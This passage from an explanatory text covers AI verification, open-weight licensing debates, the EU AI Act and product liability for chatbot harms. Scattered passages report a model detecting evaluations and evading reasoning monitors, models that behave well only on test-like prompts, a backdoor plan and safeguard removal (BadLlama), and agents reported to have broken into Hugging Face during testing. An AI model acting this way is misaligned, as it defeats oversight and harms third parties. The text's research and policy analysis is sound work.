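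The problem has continued in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Test results can mislead even if a model has no plan to deceive anyone. If its training included many examples that look like safety tests, with good answers, it may have learned to behave well only on prompts of that kind. The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied gave good answers to standard questions and bad ones when the format changed. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written remarks about being tested are an incomplete measure of how often it recognises one.

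Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar by design. In September 2015, US regulators accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to determine whether the car was in a laboratory, and if so, turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

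Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. Others later found the routine in copies of the cars' software and could show exactly what triggered it. Because people had written the routine, prosecutors could ask who had ordered it and who had known. With a trained model, there may be no such routine and no one who asked for the behaviour.

An auditor of a trained model can copy the road tests more easily than the search through the code. The auditor can build tests from real conversations, with personal details removed, and check whether the model fails as often in use as in the laboratory. Monitoring after release also does this, but it finds failures only after users have encountered them.

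### Large programs are not fully verified either

People who regard AI as software can fairly reply that this comparison sets a very high standard. Most software never goes through anything like DO-178C. Companies release office programs and websites with known faults and fix them later, and no one has read all the code in a large operating system.

Even for aircraft, nobody verifies a program by trying every input. Regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same statistics as before, showing this through tests alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft in constant flight. Engineers accept Level A software because of how people wrote, read and tested it. Meeting DO-178C does not prove that software is correct, and the written spam filter could have met the standard's strictest coverage measure with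 the museum mistake still in it.

Further checking reveals less about a trained model than about a written program. A reviewer who has read line 2 of the written filter knows what that line does with every message that reaches it, and can move on to line 3. Over time, a team can examine the whole program this way, or at least the parts that could cause an accident. But an auditor who has studied one weight in a large model has learned almost nothing, and asking the model 3,000 more questions mainly makes the estimate more precise for questions of the same kind.

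This is a good reason to limit what an unverified model can do, as aviation regulators have done by keeping networks out of Levels A and B for now. Another approach is to check each output. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies what it produces. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be scrutinized in proportion to the risk.

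## What openness means for a trained model

An outside auditor needs no permission to study a model whose weights are open, because anyone can download them. Companies often call such models open source. For ordinary programs, "open source" means that people have certain freedoms, which depend on having the source code. Programmers disagree about what a developer has to publish to give people the same freedoms with a trained model.

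### Why the freedoms depend on source code

Open source software comes with permission to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The list goes back to the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which the programmer Richard Stallman founded in 1985. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz, two FSF managers, call access to source code a precondition of these freedoms. Someone with only the compiled version of the written spam filter could run it and copy it, but would struggle to find out why the museum message went to spam. With the three lines of source code, they could correct line 1 in a minute.

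Many free programs use the GNU Project's *GNU General Public License version 3*, or GPL, which requires anyone who distributes the program to supply its source code. The licence defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and object code as any other form. So a publisher can't comply by supplying code in which a tool has replaced every meaningful name with random letters, because no programmer would choose to modify the program in that form.

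The GPL also requires distributors to provide the scripts and other code that turn the source into a running program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) regards this requirement as the core of the licence because it ties the program people run to the code they can read.

### Are weights more like a compiled program or like source code?

Some people compare a model's weights to a compiled program because training code turns data into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into a program, and neither result is easy to read. On this view, a developer who publishes only the weights has released the compiled program and withheld the source code.

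Mo Zhou, a developer of the Linux-based operating system Debian, turned this view into a practical challenge. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he described a plan to hide a backdoor in a small neural network using only a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. He wanted to see how people who call weights the preferred form would repair the network by editing its matrices.

The opposite view is based on how people change models. The GPL defines source code as the form people prefer to edit, so weights can qualify even though another program produced them. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it trained the existing weights further instead of starting again from the data, and other companies fine-tune open models in the same way. Nobody does this by editing the numbers by hand, so Zhou's challenge is partly unfair. But further training may hide a backdoor rather than remove it, as it hid the bad behaviour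 of the models that Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair.

The preferred form for modifying a model seems to depend on the change and on the size of the model. The programmer corrected the learned spam filter by adding messages and retraining, so the training messages were its preferred form. Someone who wants a large chatbot to be more polite would rather start from its weights. But to remove every trace of a misprinted painkiller dose, they would need the training data and the money for a new training run. If that run cost as little as retraining the spam filter, developers would probably go back to the data far more often.

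The original developer has both the weights and the training data and can use whichever suits the job. If open source is supposed to put users in the same position, releasing only the weights is not enough.

### What a user can do with Llama 3.1

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and called the model open source. Most people may use it without paying, even commercially. But under Meta's licence, a company that already had more than 700 million monthly users must ask for separate permission, and nobody may use the model for certain purposes, including warfare and operating critical infrastructure. Even an ordinary program released under these limits would not qualify as open source.

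A hospital could count how often the model gives a wrong dose, examine its internal activity and read Meta's long technical paper. According to the paper, about half the training text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was text in many languages. But the paper does not list the documents, so the hospital could not check whether a misprinted handbook was among them.

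The hospital may also modify the model by fine-tuning it, which would cost about $34 in computing for 10 million tokens, by the earlier estimate. Even with $53 million to spend, it could not remove the handbook from the training data and retrain the model, because it does not have that data. It may share the fine-tuned model if it includes Meta's licence, displays the words "Built with Llama" and starts the new model's name with "Llama".

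### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The same requirements apply to anything called "open source weights", so a file of weights alone does not qualify.

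The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. The developer must share data that the law allows anyone to copy and pass on. For data that people can view online and data that they can buy, the developer only has to say where to get it. For data that the developer cannot share, such as patients' records, it must give a description detailed enough that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

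OSI gives practical reasons for this rule. The law in many places lets a company train on material it is not allowed to redistribute, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. OSI expects that requiring every open model to come with all its data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of fields such as medicine.

The learned spam filter shows how much the phrase "substantially equivalent" leaves open. Suppose the firm describes its four training messages instead of publishing them. One spam message has "free" and a link, and the other has links but no "free". One innocent message has "free" but no link, and the other has a link but no "free". A skilled person writes four new messages that fit this description, but the first spam message has "free" once instead of twice, and the second has three links instead of two. Training on the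 new messages gives weights of 0.33 and 0.33 instead of 0.23 and 0.42.

The rebuilt filter sorts the original four messages correctly and repeats the museum mistake. But it gives "Feel free to call, I'm free all afternoon" a score of 0.67 and sends it to spam, while the original filter gives it 0.46 and leaves it in the inbox. The definition has no test for whether these two filters are equivalent. The firm could have avoided the difference by publishing the word and link counts, which are all the filter uses, but no such short summary exists for the text used to train a chatbot.

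Volunteers tested existing models against the definition before OSI released it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had unsuitable legal terms. The definition excludes some of the best-known open-weight models, although its critics think it is too lax.

### Objections to the definition

Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objects to the Open Source AI Definition mainly because the public cannot reproduce a model without its training data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kuhn (2024) blames this flaw on OSI's decision not to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, which he says favoured companies that already had models to sell. He also thinks OSI should have consulted the novelists,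 painters and musicians whose work ends up in training data.

OSI replies that its software definition does not require programs to be reproducible either, but only makes reproducing them possible. This is a good answer when other people can get the data, but it fails when the data is withheld, because nobody can rebuild the original model from a description of the data.

Even complete disclosure may not let others reproduce a model exactly. Hatta says the final weights depend partly on the random numbers drawn during training, the versions of the supporting software and the type of chip. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. Engineers can control much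 of this, and Hatta cites researchers who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. He proposes making exact reproducibility the new standard of openness, which would require more of developers than any current definition does.

The lawyer Mitchell (2024), in *Open Source When We Say So*, objects instead that the definition calls for "OSI-approved" terms, which makes a model's openness depend partly on one organisation's approval. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, other people told OSI's board that the definition was too closed.

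Kuhn does not claim to have the right answer. He considers freely licensed training data the ideal, but finds a table of numbers derived from that data philosophically harder to classify than a compiled program. He expects the question to take at least a decade to settle and wanted OSI to publish recommendations in the meantime.

The two sides disagree about how closely AI resembles software. OSI stresses that AI "fundamentally differs from software" and uses the difference to justify not requiring all the training data. Its critics want to keep the old standard, which is stricter. OSI also says training data is not source code because models acquire their abilities in unpredictable ways. This reasoning is weak because people may still need the data to study or change a model whose training was unpredictable.

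### The Free Software Foundation and Debian

The FSF has avoided arguing over whether weights are source code. A message on a GNU Project mailing list (2023) called that question "not crucial", because weights help control what a system does and should be free either way. Kooyman and Siewicz said in February 2025 that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code. They still wanted the training data to be free and users to be able to retrain from scratch.

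In a passage quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the FSF says the developer of a medical model may have valid moral reasons to withhold patients' data. The FSF would still call the application nonfree, but says using it to diagnose disease could be "ethically excusable". The FSF and OSI therefore agree that such models can be worth having, but disagree about whether to call them free or open.

Debian's volunteers have the more practical problem of deciding which files to distribute. In April 2025, Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) proposed keeping models out of the main archive if they came without their original training data or training program. Some of these models might satisfy OSI's definition, according to Debian's background notes. The stricter *Counter-Proposal* (2025) would have required developers to honour the licence of every work used in training.

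The main proposal's supporters admitted that almost no useful model would qualify. They also said the situation differed from the early days of free software, when one programmer could write a text editor alone. Debian's notes on the proposal say volunteers cannot easily train large models. Yet the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* says hardware is now powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly. Both statements are reasonable if they refer to models of different sizes, since a volunteer can afford nanochat's $100 training run but not a run like Llama's.

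Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that the community was underprepared to vote and that he needed to find out which existing packages it would affect. Debian voted on AI in August 2026, but the vote was about whether contributors may use AI tools in their work (*General Resolution*, 2026). Existing licensing rules did not change, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

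The FSF has since applied its position to particular cases. In April 2026 it rejected "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as crime prediction. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports the FSF's complaint that the licences don't require developers to release the training inputs or source code. After receiving notice of a copyright settlement with Anthropic, the FSF asked the company to give users its training inputs, weights, settings and source code instead of paying money, according to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*.

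The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition is still at version 1.0. In November 2026, OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced that the organisation had held the first in a series of meetings about its future.

### The AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act has separate exemptions for open-source systems and open-source models. The Act does not apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, involves a prohibited practice, or falls under the transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and similar uses. A volunteer who publishes the learned spam filter under such a licence therefore has no duties under the Act, but one who publishes a tool for ranking job applicants, which is high-risk, has the same duties as a company.

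The developer of an open-source general-purpose model does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there either. These exemptions apply only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

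To qualify for the exemption, the developer cannot charge for the model or make money from it in certain other ways, such as using people's personal data for anything other than improving security and compatibility. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or sets limits based on the number of users. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. Llama 3.1 would fail both the licence and systemic-risk conditions, because its licence has a 700-million-user clause and its training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

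The Act's conditions are looser than the definitions that programmers have proposed.

| What the developer must provide | AI Act exemption for models | Open Source AI Definition | Debian's withdrawn proposal | FSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | A public summary | Detailed information, plus any data that anyone may share | The original data | All of it, under free terms |
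| Permission for commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Act's exemption for open models makes sense for duties that publication makes less necessary. A company that builds on an open model can examine the architecture itself, so it has less need for a document describing it. Publication does not replace a risk assessment, which is a good reason to withhold the exemption from the most capable models.

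### The case for releasing weights, and the case against

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists advantages of open weights over closed models. Users can run the model on their own machines, keep their data private, fine-tune the model for their own work, or move it to another host. A hospital that depends on an open model can also keep using it after the developer loses interest. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for the United States to develop more open models.

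Open models also help researchers. Ren and colleagues needed the weights of a small Llama model to measure how editing damages it. Some studies require more than the weights. OSI describes one in which researchers added new information to the training data of a model called Olmo and watched the model memorise and forget it. They could do this because Olmo's developer had also published the training data and intermediate versions of the model.

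Openness may do less for competition than its supporters expect. Widder, West and Whittaker, whose work Hatta cites, argue that even open AI depends on resources that a few large companies control, such as computing power. With its weights rounded to one byte each, Llama 3.1 is 405 gigabytes and needs about eight 80-gigabyte chips. At $2 an hour per chip, running it all year costs about $140,000, and the company renting out the chips may also sell its own models. The argument is most convincing for training new frontier models and weaker for small models that run on a laptop. Even with a large model, customers can benefit when several hosts compete on price.

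The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. If a hosted chatbot gives the wrong painkiller dose, its developer can correct it for everyone, but the developer of an open model can't make anyone install a corrected version. Ordinary open source software has this problem too. People kept downloading vulnerable versions of the logging library Log4j after its developers had released a fix. But most of those people would have benefited from the fix, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a crime has a reason to keep the old version.

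Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. They can leave out the output filter, write their own system prompt and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. A developer can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because the user then has to teach the model the subject as well as stop it from refusing.

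How much these risks matter depends on what people can already get. If equally capable models are available to download, one more adds little danger, and restricting it would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool. The first open model with a new and dangerous ability is riskier, because its developer can't undo the release if the tests missed something. If the developer first offered the model only as a hosted service for several months, it would have time to find faults while it could still correct them for everyone.

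### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A US law against publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, so he needed a licence to publish his source code. A federal district court ruled for him in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected expression. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the 1999 ruling is not binding, and the government relaxed its rules.

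Mark and Scher (2025) favour restricting the release of dangerous models. In *Governing AI R&D*, they argue that the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. They compare weights to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate ideas to people. They interpret the Ninth Circuit's decision in Bernstein's case as denying protection to object code, but the panel left that question open because the case involved only source code.

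Another appeals court took a broader view in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. The court said a novel written in object code would still be speech even though few people could read it, just as few can read Sanskrit. Weights can also communicate ideas in some settings, as when a textbook prints 0.23 and 0.42 to show readers how a spam filter learns. It is harder to say that a file with 405 billion weights communicates ideas to people, although researchers publish such files partly so that others can study them.

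Even if weights count as speech, the government may be able to restrict their publication. The court in *Corley* upheld an order against posting the DVD program because the order targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a third appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Mark and Scher likewise expect a licensing scheme for model releases to survive if it gives developers adequate procedural safeguards. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

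## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm

Suppose the painkiller chatbot tells a parent to give a child double the correct maximum dose, and the child is hospitalized. Correcting the model will protect other families but won't compensate this one, whose chances of winning damages may depend on how a court classifies the chatbot. In a similar case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents sued OpenAI in California in autumn 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive.

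### Products, services and information

A company that sells a defective product is often strictly liable for the injuries the product causes, meaning it is liable even if nobody at the company was careless. Someone harmed by a service, such as legal advice, usually has to prove fault by showing that the provider owed a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable provider would have. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that the two kinds of claim differ in whether they concern the product itself or the conduct of the people providing the service.

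In a product claim, the family's experts could test the chatbot and show that it was unsafe. In a negligence claim, the family would also need to find out what the developer's staff knew and which tests they ran or skipped, and the developer has most of that evidence. American courts narrow this difference because they often ask whether a product's design or warnings were reasonable, which makes the developer's conduct relevant to product claims too.

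Courts in the United States and Europe have generally refused to treat information as a product. Two readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher, and in 1991 the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected their product liability claim. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

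A wrong dose from a chatbot resembles these mistakes, since it hurts someone only if a person acts on it. But a chatbot computes a new answer to each question, whereas the publishers printed sentences that an author had written. The Ninth Circuit itself suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

### Three kinds of defect and one wrong answer

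American law recognises three kinds of product defect. The table applies Epstein Becker Green's definitions to the wrong dose.

| Claim | What the family must show | The family's argument | The developer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its intended design | Nobody at the company intended a double dose | Training worked as planned, and every user gets the same weights |
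| Design defect | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous, even in its intended use | The model supplied doses with nothing to check them | A check would also block correct answers |
| Failure to warn | The maker did not adequately disclose a risk that it knew or should have known about | The chatbot stated the dose confidently and did not suggest checking it | The terms of use say that answers may be wrong |

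The usual example of a manufacturing defect is one cracked bottle from a production line that makes sound ones. The concept fits an AI model badly because every user's answers come from identical weights. A server that loaded a damaged copy of the weights would have a manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense, but that is not what happened to the family.

A lawyer could treat each answer as an item from a production line, since chance affects the wording and two parents who ask the same question may get different doses. However, the developer deliberately let chance affect the answers. The lawyer would also have to show what answer the developer intended. A dose calculator written by a programmer has a specification that settles this, but a chatbot's developer probably never wrote one for painkillers. The lawyer could point to a general statement that the model should be accurate, but then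 every mistake would be a manufacturing defect.

If no specification excluded the answer, a manufacturing claim will probably fail. A design claim can still succeed, because the court considers how dangerous the design is, even if the product matches its maker's plans.

To win a failure-to-warn claim, the family must prove that a better warning would have prevented the injury. In Florida, a person who did not read a product's warning generally loses such a claim. AI developers also struggle to decide what to warn about, because they don't know all of a model's faults in advance. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes covers every possible error but gives a parent little idea of which answers to check. A specific warning beside every dose would be more useful, and ordinary code could add it.

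### A reasonable alternative design for weights

In many US states, a person suing over a design defect must describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. For a car, this might be a fuel tank in a safer position. With a model, nobody can identify the faulty weight or say what its value should be. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says that, for this reason, AI might not fit the standard analysis, and quotes Amodei on how opaque models are.

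The difficulty is real, but the family does not need to explain the weights if it can compare the product with a version that works better. Suppose the family's experts ask the model the parent's question 1,000 times and get 10 wrong doses. They then fine-tune a copy on correct doses and get 2 when they repeat the test.

share of wrong answers avoided = 1 − (2 ÷ 10) = 80%

Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a share above 50% would support the claim that the alternative would have prevented the injury. If the fine-tuned copy had given 6 wrong doses, the share would be only 40%. The family would need access to the original weights to run this experiment, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial, so a court should order the developer early on to keep the old version.

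The developer could reply that the fine-tuned model is worse in other ways. The experts would then have to test the model on much more than painkillers to show that it was safer overall. An earlier version of the same product would be a more convincing alternative. If someone had been injured because of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, their lawyer could have pointed to the version that OpenAI restored a few days later.

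The easiest alternative design to propose is usually a change to the ordinary software around the model. For example, a programmer can describe, price and test a checked table of correct doses. Lawyers therefore have good reason to base their claims on missing checks and other product features rather than on the model's weights.

California gives claimants two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps people injured by AI, because the company that trained the model has to justify the design.

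### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that software is a product and AI systems are software. It applies whether customers run the software on their own devices or use it over the internet, so a company cannot avoid strict liability by supplying its chatbot as an online service. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

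Information is still not a product, and the directive's recitals give e-books, media files and the "mere source code of software" as examples. The better reading is that the directive does cover the chatbot's wrong dose, because the recitals refer to software causing damage "through its execution" and the chatbot produced the dose by running. Its developer might still argue that the dose was only information. Someone who publishes only a file of weights has a stronger argument that the file is mere information, but once a company builds those weights into a chatbot, the chatbot is software whether or not the weights alone are.

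A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large can expect, including the product's foreseeable uses, its intended users and whether it can learn after release. The family does not have to show that the product violated a specification or to propose an alternative design. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning.

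The directive's rules deal well with the lack of a specification, but leave open how much safety people can expect from a general-purpose chatbot. If a chatbot gives one wrong dose in 10,000 answers, a court could find it reasonably safe on average, since people don't expect doctors to be right every time either. The court could also decide that software sold to parents should never recommend a double dose for a child.

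### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Because the manufacturer usually has most of the evidence, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document.

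Courts must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
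| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption suits AI especially well. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as an example of complex technology, and say a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. The family could tell the court that the chatbot repeatedly gives the wrong dose and that the child became ill after taking that dose. The developer would then have to show that the product was safe or that something else caused the illness.

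The presumption about safety rules will help claimants less at first, because they cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until those duties apply.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. A company might have used this defence for a model that misbehaved in general after fine-tuning on insecure code, before researchers found that this could happen, but it would be hard to use now. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a company running a hosted model needs to keep up with new research. Member states may remove this defence for certain types of product.

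### Updates, modified models and open source

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by proving that a defect arose after it had sold the product. The new directive removes this defence for software updates under the manufacturer's control. If an update makes a hosted chatbot more dangerous, its developer is liable for the resulting damage. The developer is also liable if the product becomes unsafe for lack of a necessary update that the developer could have provided, although the directive itself does not oblige anyone to provide updates.

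The recitals say that a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it. This matters most for open models. A court can also reduce compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law has a test for substantial modification, such as the AI Act's rules on modified systems, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Under this second test, someone who spent $8 fine-tuning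 a model on insecure code and then sold it could be liable as its manufacturer.

The modifier escapes liability by proving that the damage came from a part the modification did not affect. This may be simple with a car, because someone who replaced the brakes can show that the airbag failed. But a company that fine-tuned all of a model's weights has no obvious unaffected part to point to, so it would need to show that the original model would probably have given the same harmful answer.

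The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes the learned spam filter is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the filter into a product is liable for any defect in it. The exemption ends if the volunteer charges for the software or collects personal data in return. As under the AI Act, collecting data only to improve the software's security or compatibility does not end the exemption.

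The open-source exemption is meant for software whose developers share the source code and let people use and change the software freely. Llama 3.1's licence limits use, so the model probably does not qualify. If a model had a more permissive licence, a court might have to decide whether publishing its weights counts as sharing source code, which programmers disagree about.

A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may share liability with the model's developer. If the model is a defective component, the injured family can claim full compensation from either company, and the two can divide the cost afterwards. The developer can defend itself by proving that the fault came from the other company's product design. Who finally pays may therefore depend on logs of the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the model's answers.

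### The losses that the directive covers

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of loss.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination or a breach of privacy, by itself |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Damage to the defective product itself |
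| Destruction or corruption of private data | Destruction or corruption of data used for work |

Under the directive, a seller can therefore be liable if a defect causes its AI agent to delete someone's only family photographs, but not if the agent sends that person's savings to the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French analysis of the directive, cites an October warning from JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses. The directive also does not cover a hiring tool that rejects women for being women, however poorly designed the tool is.

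For the losses it covers, companies cannot limit their liability through terms of use, and national laws cannot cap it. The injured person must bring a claim within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Liability normally ends ten years after the product first went on the market. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not.

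According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the same date, according to the European Parliament. The 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software was a product, still covers a chatbot already on sale, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. The outcome of an early case could therefore depend on when a hosted model last changed substantially.

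### The withdrawn AI liability directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have helped, for example, a job applicant who suffered discrimination, a harm the product directive does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

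The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in October 2026 about bringing back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the rules a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

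The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, among those who see gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Kokalari's argument is a better response to calls for more supervision than to calls for compensation, because the AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine companies but does not itself give an injured person a right to damages.

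Recent accidents during testing have added to the pressure. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Product liability fits this case badly because companies cannot claim under the directive, and a model that its developer is still testing may not be on the market. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers development and testing.

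### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have no general rule that software is a product. In *Are Apps Products?*, Sanchez (2026) finds that trial courts disagree about apps because they have no guiding authority. Some judges classify a whole platform as a service, while others consider each feature separately.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot concerns Character A.I., an app for talking to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became attached to several of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company also argued that strict liability did not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

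In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue. It noted that earlier courts had separated ideas and images from the physical or digital things that carry them. For instance, a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim was that its design had distracted a driver. The judge applied the same distinction and held that Character A.I. was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

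Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. She also objected that the characters imitated human habits, such as hesitating and appearing to type. The court treated these as design choices and said the harmful conversations had been possible only because of them. It did not hold that a sentence from a chatbot is itself a product.

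Most of these alleged defects were in the ordinary software around the model, where an alternative design is easy to describe. The human mannerisms are harder to classify because they can also come from training. The family in the painkiller case could use the ruling to argue that the app should have had a dose table. The ruling would be less likely to cover a claim that the sentence containing the dose was itself defective.

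The court also declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. It said the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". A court that doubts whether the output expresses anything might also doubt whether the exclusion for "ideas or expressions" covers it.

*Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) points out that the court also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model, so it might be liable as the maker of a component. The developer of a foundation model could face the same argument over another firm's product.

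The ruling has limited authority. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts need not follow the decision. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the product question. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the decision would encourage more lawsuits but warned that early victories might give claimants false hope.

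### The ChatGPT cases

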